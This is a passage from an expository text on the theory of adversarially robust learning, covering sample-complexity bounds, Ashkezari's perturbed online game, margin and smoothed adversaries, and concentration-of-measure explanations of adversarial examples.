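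4. **Thin out the vote.** A suitable selection of the chosen candidates, with a size of order v*, changes these shares by less than 1/18. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right on every perturbation of every training example.
5. **Count the examples that matter.** Each remaining candidate came from n training examples, so the vote depends on only k examples in all, where k is of order v·v*.

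The last step is a *compression* argument like the one for CycleRobust. Here the k examples can come from anywhere in the sample of m and their order matters, so there are at most m^k ways to pick them. The probability of returning a predictor with robust risk above ε is therefore at most

m^k · e^(−ε(m−k)).

If k were 10, 1,538 examples would be enough for ε = δ = 0.05. For CycleRobust, k can be as large as the Littlestone dimension, but for the boosted vote k depends only on v and v*.

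The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, so every class that is learnable against the arbitrary adversary in the realizable online game is also robustly learnable from random examples for every known U. Thresholds on the real line are robustly learnable but not online learnable. The arbitrary adversary is therefore strictly stronger in this comparison, because it leaves fewer classes learnable.

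### The cost in examples

For several years it was unclear whether the number of examples needed had to grow exponentially with v. Two papers from 2026 show that it does not. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces the number to order v/ε in the realizable case at fixed confidence. Bagging fits functions to random subsamples of the data and takes a vote among them, whereas boosting chooses each subsample in response to earlier errors. The paper's bagging method needs only on the order of v* robust fits.

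If each input has at most k perturbations, the earlier bound for a single robust fit was about v·log(k)/ε. Bagging removes the log(k) factor, though its vote may lie outside H. This factor can be large. For a small colour photograph in which each of the 3,072 numbers can change by up to 8/255, k can reach 17^3,072, and log₂ k is then about 12,600. For learners that have only an attack oracle, the result also improves on the majority vote of CycleRobust predictors. It reduces the number of oracle calls from exponential in v and v* to polynomial in both, multiplied by lit(H).

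Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved bounds of order

(v + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and (v + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

These match the lower bounds for learning without an attacker. Robustness therefore adds at most a constant factor to the number of examples needed to guarantee success for every distribution, whatever the perturbation sets are.

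This result concerns the worst distribution, and even on an easy one, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser cited a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) about telling apart two spherical clouds of points in d dimensions. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √d/log d. The two results are compatible because ordinary learning of such a distribution takes far fewer examples than the general bound allows. The bounds also cover only the number of examples. Robust fitting is a hard computation for neural networks, and learning from fewer examples doesn't make it easier.

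### Classes of infinite VC dimension

A finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning, but it isn't necessary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, gave an example where the inputs are infinite lists of numbers and the functions, which divide them with a flat boundary through the origin, have infinite VC dimension. If the attacker can change every number except the first d, a robustly correct function can rely only on those d, so the learner can ignore the rest. This leaves a d-dimensional problem, which takes on the order of d/ε examples.

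In this example the learner must be told which numbers the attacker can change. Many methods use only the perturbations of their training examples. Montasser and colleagues called these methods *local* and counted adversarial training among them. They proved that local learners can fail on problems that are trivial for a learner given all of U.

The proof uses many separate groups of three inputs. In each group, every function in H labels one input 1 and another 0, while the third, z, may have either label. The attacker can turn exactly one of the first two inputs into z. A learner that knows U can tell which one and give z the same label, without any examples. A local learner that hasn't seen either clean input from a group can only guess z's label. With 3m equally likely groups and m examples, it sees inputs from at most a third of the groups, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/6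 for some choice of U.

Montasser and colleagues constructed the *global one-inclusion graph*, which takes all of U into account, to characterize exactly which classes are learnable. For a given n, each vertex is a collection of n labelled examples on which some function in H is robustly correct. An edge joins two vertices that differ in only one example, provided the two differing examples have opposite labels and can both be turned into the same input z.

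Each edge represents a choice for a learner that has n − 1 training examples and must label z, which could have come from either of two clean inputs with different labels. Pointing the edge towards one vertex means giving z the label it has there, so directing every edge defines a learner. Suppose the true data are the n examples of some vertex, and the learner trains on all but one of them, left out at random. It can fail on the missing example only if one of that example's edges points away from the vertex. The expected robust risk is therefore at most the largest number of examples with such edges at any vertex, divided by n.

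The best learner of this kind chooses the directions that minimize this largest number. When it is given 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust risk is at most four times that of any other learner given n examples.

The graph also gives a dimension D that plays the role of the VC dimension. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph, however its edges are directed, has a vertex with at least n/3 examples whose edges point away from it. A class is robustly learnable for a given U exactly when D is finite, and the number of examples needed is of order D/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times the VC dimension. The 2026 upper bound by Hanneke and Shaeiri, together with the earlier lower bound of order D/ε, implies this conjecture.

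The characterization is hard to use, though. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) notes that the graph may have infinitely many vertices and edges. Montasser and colleagues themselves hoped for an equivalent dimension that would be simpler to describe.

### Perturbations without limit

Under either convention for the labels, robust learning doesn't turn into online learning when U(x) contains every possible input. Larger perturbation sets therefore don't simply bring the perturbation adversary closer to the arbitrary one.

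Under the constant-in-the-ball convention, the attacker can then turn any clean input into any other and keep the original label. If a predictor outputs both labels, the attacker can always find a point where the predictor is wrong, so the predictor's robust risk is 100 per cent. Only a constant predictor can be robustly correct, so robustly realizable data must have the same label everywhere, and a single example reveals it. Montasser and colleagues pointed out that this works even if H contains all functions on an infinite set of inputs, a class that is not learnable in either the ordinary PAC setting or the online setting.

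For thresholds on the numbers from 0 to 1, increasing γ has a gradual effect. Robust realizability requires a gap of at least 2γ between clean inputs with different labels, which is 0.06 when γ = 0.03. At γ = 0.5 the gap would have to span the whole interval, so every clean input must have the same label. As γ grows, the attacker can do more, but the assumption also rules out more of the distributions that would have been hard to learn.

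Dropping the assumption doesn't make the guarantee more useful. If heights are spread evenly and the true cut is 0.5, every predictor has a robust risk of at least 2γ for any γ up to 0.25. At γ = 0.25, the true function has a robust risk of 50 per cent, the same as a predictor that labels everyone tall. An agnostic learner may come within 5 percentage points of the best function in H, but that only guarantees a robust risk of at most 55 per cent.

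The exact-in-the-ball convention has the opposite effect. If the predictor is wrong on even one input, the attacker can turn every clean input into that one, so the robust risk is either 0 or 100 per cent and the learner has to find the true function exactly. In the earlier example with evenly spread heights, the cut at 0.5001 had a robust risk of 6.01 per cent for γ = 0.03, which rises to 50.01 per cent for γ = 0.25 and 100 per cent for γ = 0.5.

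Random examples usually can't reveal the cut exactly. If the heights are evenly spread, no finite sample determines it, so even at γ = 0.03 the learner's risk will almost certainly be at least 6 per cent. The theorem about classes of finite VC dimension therefore depends on the constant convention. If the inputs are restricted to the whole numbers from 1 to 1,023, all equally likely, the learner can find the cut exactly, but it needs many examples because it must see the number immediately on each side. A sample of 3,772 is enough for 95 per cent confidence that it has seen both.

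If U(x) contains every input, a learner can fail under the exact convention even when the class has only two functions. Suppose the functions disagree only on one input z, and the clean distribution only yields inputs x other than z. The examples then carry no information about which function is true. If both are equally likely, any learner is wrong about z at least half the time on average, and whenever it is wrong, the attacker can turn every x into z. In the realizable online game, an arbitrary adversary can force only one mistake on this class, because the learner finds out z's label as soon as it gets z wrong.

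| Hypothesis class | Random sample, every perturbation allowed, constant labels | Random sample, every perturbation allowed, exact labels | Online game, realizable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions on an infinite set | One example is enough | Not learnable | Unlimited mistakes |
| Thresholds on the real line | One example is enough | Not learnable | Unlimited mistakes |
| Two functions that differ on one input | One example is enough | Not learnable | At most one mistake |

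Under the constant convention, robust learning differs from ordinary online learning even when the adversary also chooses the clean inputs, as in the game that Ashkezari defined. If every perturbation is allowed and the data are robustly realizable, the first label determines all later ones, so the learner makes at most one mistake. Under the exact convention, the learner lacks the feedback it needs. With local equivalence queries, it can again learn any class of finite Littlestone dimension.

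## An online game with perturbed inputs

In the last section, the perturbation adversary started from random clean inputs, and a learner who knew U could still learn thresholds. Thresholds become unlearnable when the arbitrary adversary picks the inputs itself. Ashkezari combined the two settings in a game where the adversary picks both the clean examples and their perturbations. The learner knows U, and each round goes as follows.

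1. The adversary shows an input z.
2. The learner predicts a label.
3. The adversary reveals a clean input x and its label y. It may choose any x that it could have turned into z, so z must be in U(x).
4. If the prediction was not y, it counts as a mistake.

A perturbed input keeps the label of the clean input. In the realizable version, some function in H must be robustly correct on every revealed example, not just correct on the z that the adversary showed.

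This adversary can never force more mistakes than the adversary in the ordinary online game, and sometimes it can force only far fewer, even though it can disguise its inputs.

### Trees of pairs

To guarantee a mistake, the adversary needs two clean inputs, x₀ and x₁, that it can perturb into the same z. It shows the learner z, then reveals x₀ with label 0 if the learner predicts 1, or x₁ with label 1 if the learner predicts 0. Either way, some function in H must still be robustly correct on everything revealed so far.

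Ashkezari's version of the Littlestone tree therefore has, at each branching point, a pair of clean inputs x₀ and x₁ that share a perturbation. One branch stands for x₀ with label 0 and the other for x₁ with label 1. For every path from top to bottom, some function in H must be robustly correct on every example along it. The dimension L_U(H) is the depth of the deepest such tree, or infinity if there are such trees of every depth. If the attacker can't change anything, the two inputs in each pair must be the same, and L_U(H) equals lit(H).

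Ashkezari proved that L_U(H) equals the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner. The adversary forces that many by following the deepest tree. Proving that some learner makes no more than that is harder, because z may have come from many clean inputs, not just two.

The proof starts with an easier game, the *orientation game*, in which the adversary names x₀ and x₁ before the learner predicts. The learner keeps the set V of functions that are robustly correct on all the examples so far. It works out which functions in V would remain after each possible answer, and predicts the label whose remaining set has the larger dimension. As with the Standard Optimal Algorithm, each mistake lowers the dimension of V by at least one, so the learner makes at most L_U(H) mistakes.

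In the full game, when the learner sees z, it lists as candidates the clean inputs that could have become z, once with label 0 and once with label 1, leaving out any labelled input on which no function in V is robustly correct. It then applies the orientation strategy to every pair of candidates with opposite labels. If a candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts that candidate's label. Two candidates with opposite labels can't both win all their comparisons, because they would have been compared with each other. If no candidate wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts 1. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the true clean input must have lost at least one comparison, which is a mistake in the orientation game, where at most L_U(H) mistakes are possible.

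The same equality holds for more than two labels, even infinitely many. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) adapts Littlestone's tree to a related game in which the people being classified can manipulate their own features. This game also reduces to the ordinary online game when no one can manipulate their features.

In the agnostic version, Ashkezari showed that the best possible expected regret over T rounds is at least of order √(L_U(H)·T) and at most of order √(L_U(H)·T·ln T). This regret is lenient to the learner, because a function in H is counted as wrong if any perturbation of the clean input would fool it, while the learner is counted as wrong only if it errs on the z it saw. If every function in H can be fooled in every round, even a learner that is always wrong has zero regret.

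### Comparing L_U(H) with the Littlestone dimension

Ashkezari compared the two dimensions only for the case without perturbations. The comparisons here follow from the definitions but are not results from the paper.

L_U(H) is never larger than lit(H). Given a tree of pairs of depth d, we can replace each pair with a common perturbation z of its two inputs. For every path, some function in H is right on all permitted perturbations of the clean inputs along that path, including the chosen ones, so the new tree is an ordinary Littlestone tree of depth d.

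A class that is learnable against the arbitrary adversary is therefore learnable in Ashkezari's game for every U. The adversary gains moves by perturbing inputs but loses more to the realizability condition. Each clean example must now fit a function that is correct on all of U(x), so the learner can infer more about that function from it.

For thresholds on the real line, letting the attacker move each input by up to a fixed γ doesn't help the learner. For any z, let x₀ = z − γ and x₁ = z + γ. A threshold is robustly correct on x₀ with label 0 exactly when its cut is above z, and on x₁ with label 1 exactly when its cut is at or below z. Labeling an unperturbed z as 0 or 1 puts the same two conditions on the cut. Replacing each z in an ordinary Littlestone tree for thresholds with the pair (x₀, x₁) therefore gives a tree of pairs of the same depth, so L_U(H) is infinite.

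Suppose heights run from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.03. The adversary shows 0.5. If the learner answers "tall", the adversary reveals a person of height 0.47 who is not tall, so the cut must be above 0.5. It next shows 0.75, which could have come from 0.72 or 0.78, and can continue like this forever. Against the same perturbations, 74 random clean examples were enough for a robust risk of 5 per cent. Random clean inputs rarely fall where the learner's cut is vulnerable, but this adversary can put an input there in every round.

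With finite precision, perturbations help the learner slightly. If inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 1,023 and the attacker can move them by 50, this trick works only for z between 51 and 973. That leaves 924 groups of cuts to tell apart, so L_U(H) is log₂ 924 rounded down, which is nine, compared with ten without perturbations. Even if the attacker can move inputs by 400, the dimension is seven.

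Very large perturbations have the opposite effect. For thresholds on the numbers from 0 to 1, L_U(H) is infinite when γ is below 0.5 and at most 1 when γ is 0.5 or more. If U(x) is the whole space, L_U(H) is at most 1 for every class, because the first label determines all the others.

The dimension can rise as well as fall when the perturbation sets grow. Let H contain two functions on the inputs a, b, c and d. Both label a 0 and d 1. One labels b 0 and c 1, and the other does the reverse. Without perturbations the dimension is 1, because the adversary can show b, on which the two functions disagree. If the attacker can turn b and c into each other, neither function is robustly correct on b or c, so only a and d can occur as clean inputs, and the dimension is 0. If the attacker can also turn a and d into b, the dimension is 1 again, because b could now have come from a, which is labeled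 0, or from d, which is labeled 1.

A finite L_U(H) also guarantees robust learning from a random sample. One can run CycleRobust with Ashkezari's learner, giving the learner the clean example along with each perturbation that fools it. The learner still makes at most L_U(H) mistakes when it updates only after a mistake, so the earlier proof applies with L_U(H) in place of lit(H).

For any given U, this puts Ashkezari's game between the two older settings. Every class learnable in the ordinary online game is learnable in Ashkezari's game, and every class learnable in Ashkezari's game is robustly learnable from random examples. Neither converse is true. Thresholds with a small γ are robustly learnable from random examples but have infinite L_U(H). If every perturbation is allowed, the class of all functions on an infinite set has L_U(H) = 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

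### What the learner needs to know

Ashkezari asked whether a learner needs to see the clean input after each round. If it sees only z and y, the Standard Optimal Algorithm still makes at most lit(H) mistakes, by the argument of Montasser and colleagues for attackers with unknown perturbation sets. But L_U(H) no longer gives the right number of mistakes, as the following example shows.

The example uses n yes-or-no questions and all 2^n possible answer sheets. A question may be tagged with one of the sheets. The attacker may remove a question's tag or, if it has none, add any tag. H contains one function for each sheet. Each function gives its sheet's answer to untagged questions and questions tagged with that sheet, and the opposite answer to questions tagged with any other sheet. It is therefore robustly correct only on questions tagged with its own sheet.

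If the adversary has to reveal the clean input, the first tag identifies the correct sheet, so the learner makes at most one mistake. Otherwise, the adversary can show each question without a tag and contradict every answer, which forces n mistakes.

The learner may also know only that the true perturbation sets are among a finite number of candidates. One of Ashkezari's methods runs a separate learner for each candidate and predicts by majority vote. It removes every learner that errs and starts a new phase with all of them when none is left. With 1,024 candidates, the vote can be wrong at most 11 times in each phase. The learner with the true sets errs at most L_U(H) times in total, so there are at most L_U(H) + 1 phases. If the dimension L_U(H) is 1 for the true sets, the vote makes at most 22 mistakes, even if the dimension is infinite for other candidates.

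### Spare margin

The adversary beats threshold classifiers by placing clean inputs just close enough to the threshold for a perturbation to reach it. It can't do this if clean inputs must be further from the threshold than a perturbation can move them.

For weighted sums, suppose every clean input is at least γ from the boundary and the attacker can move it at most α, with α less than γ. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) showed that every perturbed input is then at least γ − α from the boundary. Let u be the weight vector of length 1 that has margin γ on the clean inputs, and let δ be the perturbation of an input x with label y. Then y(u·(x + δ)) = y(u·x) + y(u·δ), where the first term is at least γ and the second is at least −α.

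The Perceptron's bound of (R/γ)² mistakes therefore still applies, but with the smaller margin. A perturbation can also make an input longer, so R becomes R + α, and the bound is

((R + α)/(γ − α))².

For inputs of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 100 without an attacker. Perturbations of length 0.05 raise it to (1.05/0.05)² = 441, and perturbations of length 0.09 raise it to 11,881. Perturbations of length 0.1 leave no margin, so there is no bound.

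For thresholds with cuts between 0 and 1, a clean margin of 0.04 and perturbations of up to 0.03 leave a margin of at least 0.01. The earlier calculation for a margin of 0.01 applies, so the learner makes at most five mistakes.

The learner's update rule also matters. Charles and colleagues studied adversarial training on two clean points, opposite each other and each at distance γ from the best boundary. One kind of learner responds to each attack by picking any boundary that correctly separates all the clean and perturbed examples so far. In the worst case, attacks on this learner keep succeeding for a number of rounds exponential in the number of input values. A learner that instead takes gradient steps on the perturbed examples, using the logistic loss, needs a number of steps at most polynomial in 1/(γ − α) to move its boundary out of the attacker's reach.

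Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, extended the idea of spare margin to every class H, and to arbitrary labels. They compared the learner with the best function in H, but counted that function as wrong whenever it errs anywhere within γ of the input shown. Suppose N balls of radius γ are enough to cover the input space, and let v be the VC dimension of H. Their learner makes at most

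√(T·v·ln(eN/v))

more mistakes in expectation than this benchmark, and the Littlestone dimension plays no part.

To see why, suppose the learner rounds every input to the centre of a covering ball that contains it. A function that is right everywhere within γ of the input is also right at that centre. The learner therefore needs to consider only the labellings of the N centres that H can produce, of which there are at most (eN/v)^v.

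For thresholds between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.01, 50 balls are enough, and thresholds can label their centres in 51 ways. If one threshold meets the margin condition throughout, a majority vote again makes at most five mistakes (log₂ 51, rounded down). If the labels are arbitrary, a weighted vote has an expected regret against the benchmark of at most about 140 over 10,000 rounds. Reducing γ to 0.0001 raises the majority vote's bound only from five mistakes to 12. The Perceptron's bound grows with 1/γ², so the same reduction would multiply it by 10,000.

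In return, the bound depends on the size of the input space. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, ln N can be as large as d·ln(1 + 2/γ). Montasser and colleagues proved that for every input space, the bound is tight for some class, so this dependence can't be removed in general. The Perceptron's bound doesn't depend explicitly on d, but it grows with the length of the input vectors, which in practice tends to increase with d. A photograph with 3,072 values between 0 and 1 can have length up to about 55.

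### Noise that the adversary doesn't control

When the adversary picks perturbations of size γ, thresholds stay unlearnable. When chance picks them, thresholds become learnable.

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, studied a game in which the adversary picks a number between 0 and 1 and random noise between −γ/2 and γ/2 then shifts it. The labels can be arbitrary. They proved that some learner has a regret against thresholds of at most

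2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For 10,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, this bound is about 913. Without noise, an adversary can force a regret of 5,000. Even with much fainter noise, at γ = 10⁻⁹, the bound rises only to about 1,075. Rakhlin and colleagues therefore called the Littlestone dimension a brittle notion that may be too restrictive in the real world, where some noise is unavoidable.

More generally, a *smoothed* adversary picks a distribution for each input whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution, such as the uniform one. With a uniform base distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary must spread each input's distribution over at least a hundredth of the interval.

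This protects a learner of thresholds when the labels are realizable. If the learner uses the halfway rule, every mistake at least halves the gap between the largest number labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so after 20 mistakes the gap is less than a millionth. The next input then falls into the gap with probability less than one in 10,000, so over 10,000 rounds the learner can expect fewer than 21 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes still grows without limit, with the logarithm of T, whereas a spare margin limits the total however long the game lasts.

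For a general class of VC dimension v, smoothing gives regret of order √(v·T·log(T/σ)). *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) shows that even a smoothed adversary who reacts to earlier rounds can force only slightly more regret than a learner incurs in agnostic learning from random examples.

A learner with spare margin can create this protection for itself. If the best function is right everywhere within γ of the input shown, the learner can add random noise of that size before it predicts. The best function is still right on the noisy inputs, which have the same distribution as a smoothed adversary's. Montasser and colleagues used tools from smoothed online learning to derive a slightly more general version of their bound.

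### Constrained adversaries

Rakhlin and colleagues described all these adversaries in one framework. In each round, the adversary picks a distribution from a set of permitted distributions, which may depend on its earlier moves. Random sampling and free choice are again the two extremes. A *constrained* adversary may use any distribution over a permitted set of moves, including one that gives one move with certainty.

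Ashkezari's adversary is constrained in this sense. It chooses a clean example and a perturbation, and it may choose any pair that keeps the data robustly realizable. An adversary that must leave spare margin is also constrained, but more strictly. The table compares the two adversaries' effects on thresholds between 0 and 1.

| Adversary | What it may choose in each round | Are thresholds learnable? |
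|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Any input | No |
| Small steps | Any input within a fixed distance of the last one | No |
| Ashkezari's, with γ below 0.5 | A clean example and a perturbation, if the data stay robustly realizable | No |
| Spare margin | Any input at least a fixed distance from the true cut | Yes |
| Smoothed | A distribution that isn't too concentrated | Yes |
| Hybrid | Only the label, as the input is random | Yes |

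Rakhlin and colleagues used the small-steps restriction in a different problem, where the learner picks a list of numbers and its loss is a weighted sum of them. In that problem, reducing the permitted step reduces the regret proportionally. The restriction doesn't help with thresholds, because the adversary's binary search can start with a permitted step and then halve it each time.

The hybrid adversary chooses every label but no inputs. Rakhlin and colleagues showed that when the inputs are random, adversarial labels raise the best possible regret by at most a constant factor compared with random labels. In agnostic online learning, the arbitrary adversary's extra power therefore comes from choosing the inputs.

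Blanchard and Kpotufe found which classes are learnable when the permitted distributions are the same in every round. Their condition again resembles a Littlestone tree. At each stage, some permitted distribution must produce, with probability at least ε, an input that lets the adversary force a mistake and still continue to the next stage. The class is learnable exactly when, for every ε above zero, the number of stages is limited.

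For thresholds, this means there must be one fixed distribution such that every interval that is very unlikely under it is also very unlikely under every permitted distribution. Smoothed adversaries meet this condition. It fails for an adversary that freely picks one input in a hundred while the rest are uniformly random, because that adversary can put a probability of 1 per cent on an arbitrarily short interval. It can force a mistake about once in a hundred rounds forever.

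For weighted sums, the condition is the same, except that regions between two parallel flat boundaries replace intervals. The learner doesn't need to know which distributions are permitted. In the realizable case, Blanchard and Kpotufe's learner finds the region where all the remaining functions output 0 and the region where they all output 1. It then predicts the label of the region nearer the input, so on a line it follows the halfway rule.

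Blanchard and Kpotufe's version of the framework can't include spare margin, because which inputs are too close to the boundary depends on the true function. Rakhlin and colleagues' version can, because the permitted moves may depend on the labels the adversary has already given.

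## When a small perturbation does as much harm as a free choice

In the example of evenly spread heights, only about 6 per cent of people were close enough to the learner's error for a perturbation to reach it. But in some distributions where each input consists of thousands of numbers, almost every input lies close to an error, even if errors are very rare. A perturbation adversary can then fool a fixed predictor almost as often as an attacker who may choose any input.

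The reason is *concentration of measure*, a property of distributions in which nearly all inputs lie close to any region with non-negligible probability. The relevant region here is the *error region*, the set of inputs on which the predictor disagrees with the true function. Under the exact-in-the-ball convention, the robust risk for perturbations of length up to b is the probability that a clean input lies within b of the error region.

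### The Gaussian case

Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in a small colour photograph, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of an input then averages 3,072, so a typical input has length about 55. If a predictor errs on 1 per cent of inputs, how far can these errors be from the other inputs?

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) state and extend in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, gives the answer. Among all regions of a given probability, a *half-space*, which contains everything beyond some flat boundary, is the hardest to reach by a small step. If the error region has probability α, the share of inputs within Euclidean distance b of it is therefore at least

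Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + b),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. For α = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(α) is about −2.33. At b = 2.33 the sum is 0, and Φ(0) is one half. At b = 4.65 the sum is 2.33, and Φ(2.33) is 0.99. So at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99 per cent lie within 4.65, which is about 8 per cent of an input's typical length.

As the error rate falls, the distance from a typical input to the nearest error grows very slowly. If the predictor errs on one input in a million, half of all inputs may still lie within 4.75 of an error. Keeping half of them more than 10 away would require an error rate below about 10⁻²³.

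The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula because an input's position along any one direction has a standard normal distribution, however many dimensions there are. A half-space containing 1 per cent of the inputs therefore always starts 2.33 from the centre. With one coordinate, a change of 2.33 is more than twice the typical size of the input. With 3,072 coordinates, the typical input is much longer, so the same change is only about 4 per cent of its length.

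A half-space is the best arrangement of errors for the defender, and ordinary learners may do worse. Suppose the true function is the sign of a weighted sum and the learned weights are slightly off. The errors then fill a thin wedge between the true boundary and the learned one. However thin it is, the wedge runs along the whole learned boundary, so half of all inputs lie within 0.67 of an error and 99 per cent within 2.58. The same thing happened with the cut at 0.5001, but here almost every input is close enough to an error to be at risk.

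These figures assume a limit on the Euclidean length of the change. Image benchmarks usually limit the change to each number instead, which makes the guarantee much weaker. A change of 0.084 to every number has a Euclidean length of 4.65. If the errors are in a half-space that depends equally on all the numbers, an attacker can reach it from 99 per cent of inputs with a change of this size. But if the predictor errs only when one particular number exceeds 2.33, the attacker can raise that number by just 0.084, and the robust risk is about 1.25 per cent. Prescott and colleagues proved that no arrangement of errors gives a lower robust risk against this kind of attacker.

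### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, tested whether trained networks behave like this. They used artificial data so that they knew the true label of every input. Each input was a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label was the sphere it was on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points.

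They then attacked it by starting from a random point on the inner sphere and taking small steps that raised the loss, returning to the sphere after each one. The altered point therefore kept its true label and was as likely to occur as any other point on the sphere. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

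The isoperimetric inequality for spheres explains why errors can be rare and yet near. If a predictor errs on a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and only 0.23 for one in ten million. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest that the rate allowed. So the design made little difference, and moving errors much further away required making far fewer of them.

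The same geometry makes adversarial examples hard to recognise. Any reasonably accurate predictor makes most of its errors near inputs it gets right. In the Gaussian example with errors in a half-space, only about one error in 6,000 is more than 2.33 away from a correctly classified input. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defender can't hope to find a feature that distinguishes an attacker's errors on the spheres from ordinary ones.

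If the error rate is exactly zero, the argument no longer applies. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, which in suitably rotated coordinates z₁, …, z₅₀₀ computes the sum

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner sphere" if it is below 1. This network is right everywhere if all the coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points they all did, and the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. On a random point the squares are all small and of similar size, so coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards a direction whose coefficient is too high.

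Ordinary training doesn't necessarily preserve a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network with correct coefficients and trained it further, errors appeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while making the worst case worse. But *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on the spheres, with or without an attacker, after training on a modest number of points.

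### The general theorems

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated distribution. Its theorem uses the *concentration function* α(b), the largest share of inputs that can lie more than b away from a region of probability at least one half. If a predictor's error rate is greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error, and at most a share α(b₂) lie farther than b₁ + b₂ from one.

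To prove this, let S be the set of inputs more than b₁ away from every error, and suppose S had probability at least one half. Then at most a share α(b₁) of all inputs would lie more than b₁ away from S. The error region is larger than that, so some error would lie within b₁ of a point in S, which contradicts the definition of S. Therefore more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Because these inputs make up at least half of the total, all but at most a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of one of them, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

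The theorem covers many distributions, including spheres, Gaussians and any input made up of n independent parts, where the attacker may replace a limited number of parts. In this last case, if the error region has probability α, an attacker who replaces up to b parts can reach it from at least a share 1 − e^(−b²/n)/α of inputs. For 3,072 parts and an error rate of 1 per cent, 169 replacements are enough for 99 per cent of inputs. That is 5.5 per cent of the parts, and this percentage shrinks as n grows, because the required number of replacements grows only with √n.

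Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a different kind of theorem, which doesn't assume that the predictor makes any errors on clean inputs. The inputs are points in a cube, lists of n numbers between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the predictor assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to an even spread over the whole cube. A random input from the class is then either already misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a point that the predictor puts in another class, with probability at least

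1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If two classes are each spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.94 per cent. A change of length 1 is small in 3,072 dimensions, where two random points of the cube are about 23 apart.

Geometrically, this theorem means that a boundary dividing a cube between two sizeable classes must pass close to almost every point. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes the same effect for spheres and balls. The theorem uses the constant-in-the-ball convention, so it holds even for the true function, and crossing the boundary may change the right answer as well as the predictor's. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) accordingly treats Shafahi and colleagues' result as being about changes in the predictor's answer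 and keeps it separate from results about the error region.

Neither theorem contradicts the result that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. That result guarantees low robust risk only if some function in the class already has low robust risk. In the Gaussian case, if each label covers at least 1 per cent of inputs, at least 98 per cent of inputs lie within distance 4.65 of inputs with either label. No function can then be robustly correct against perturbations of that length under the constant convention, so the result guarantees little.

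The theorems also assume that the predictor doesn't change between attacks. If the true function is in H, a learner that gets feedback and can update keeps its mistake bound even on concentrated data.

### Are images concentrated?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so photographs fill very little of the cube, which greatly weakens Shafahi and colleagues' bound. If every number in one class is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 instead of between 0 and 1, U is 2^3,072, or about 10^925, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18.4. Two typical members of that class are 11.3 apart, so by then the attacker could replace one image with another. The bound is weak for limits on the change per pixel even when U is 1, and at a limit of 8/255 it guarantees nothing.

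Having more pixels doesn't by itself make images more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection, by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical ones. They proved that the perturbations no classifier can resist become exactly b times as long, as do the images. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values. Classifiers for the photographs were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the photographs being more varied and less tightly clustered.

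*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) raises a related objection to all arguments of this type. Most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, but natural images may not be typical points. If they lie deep inside their class's region, the geometry doesn't explain why small changes fool networks.

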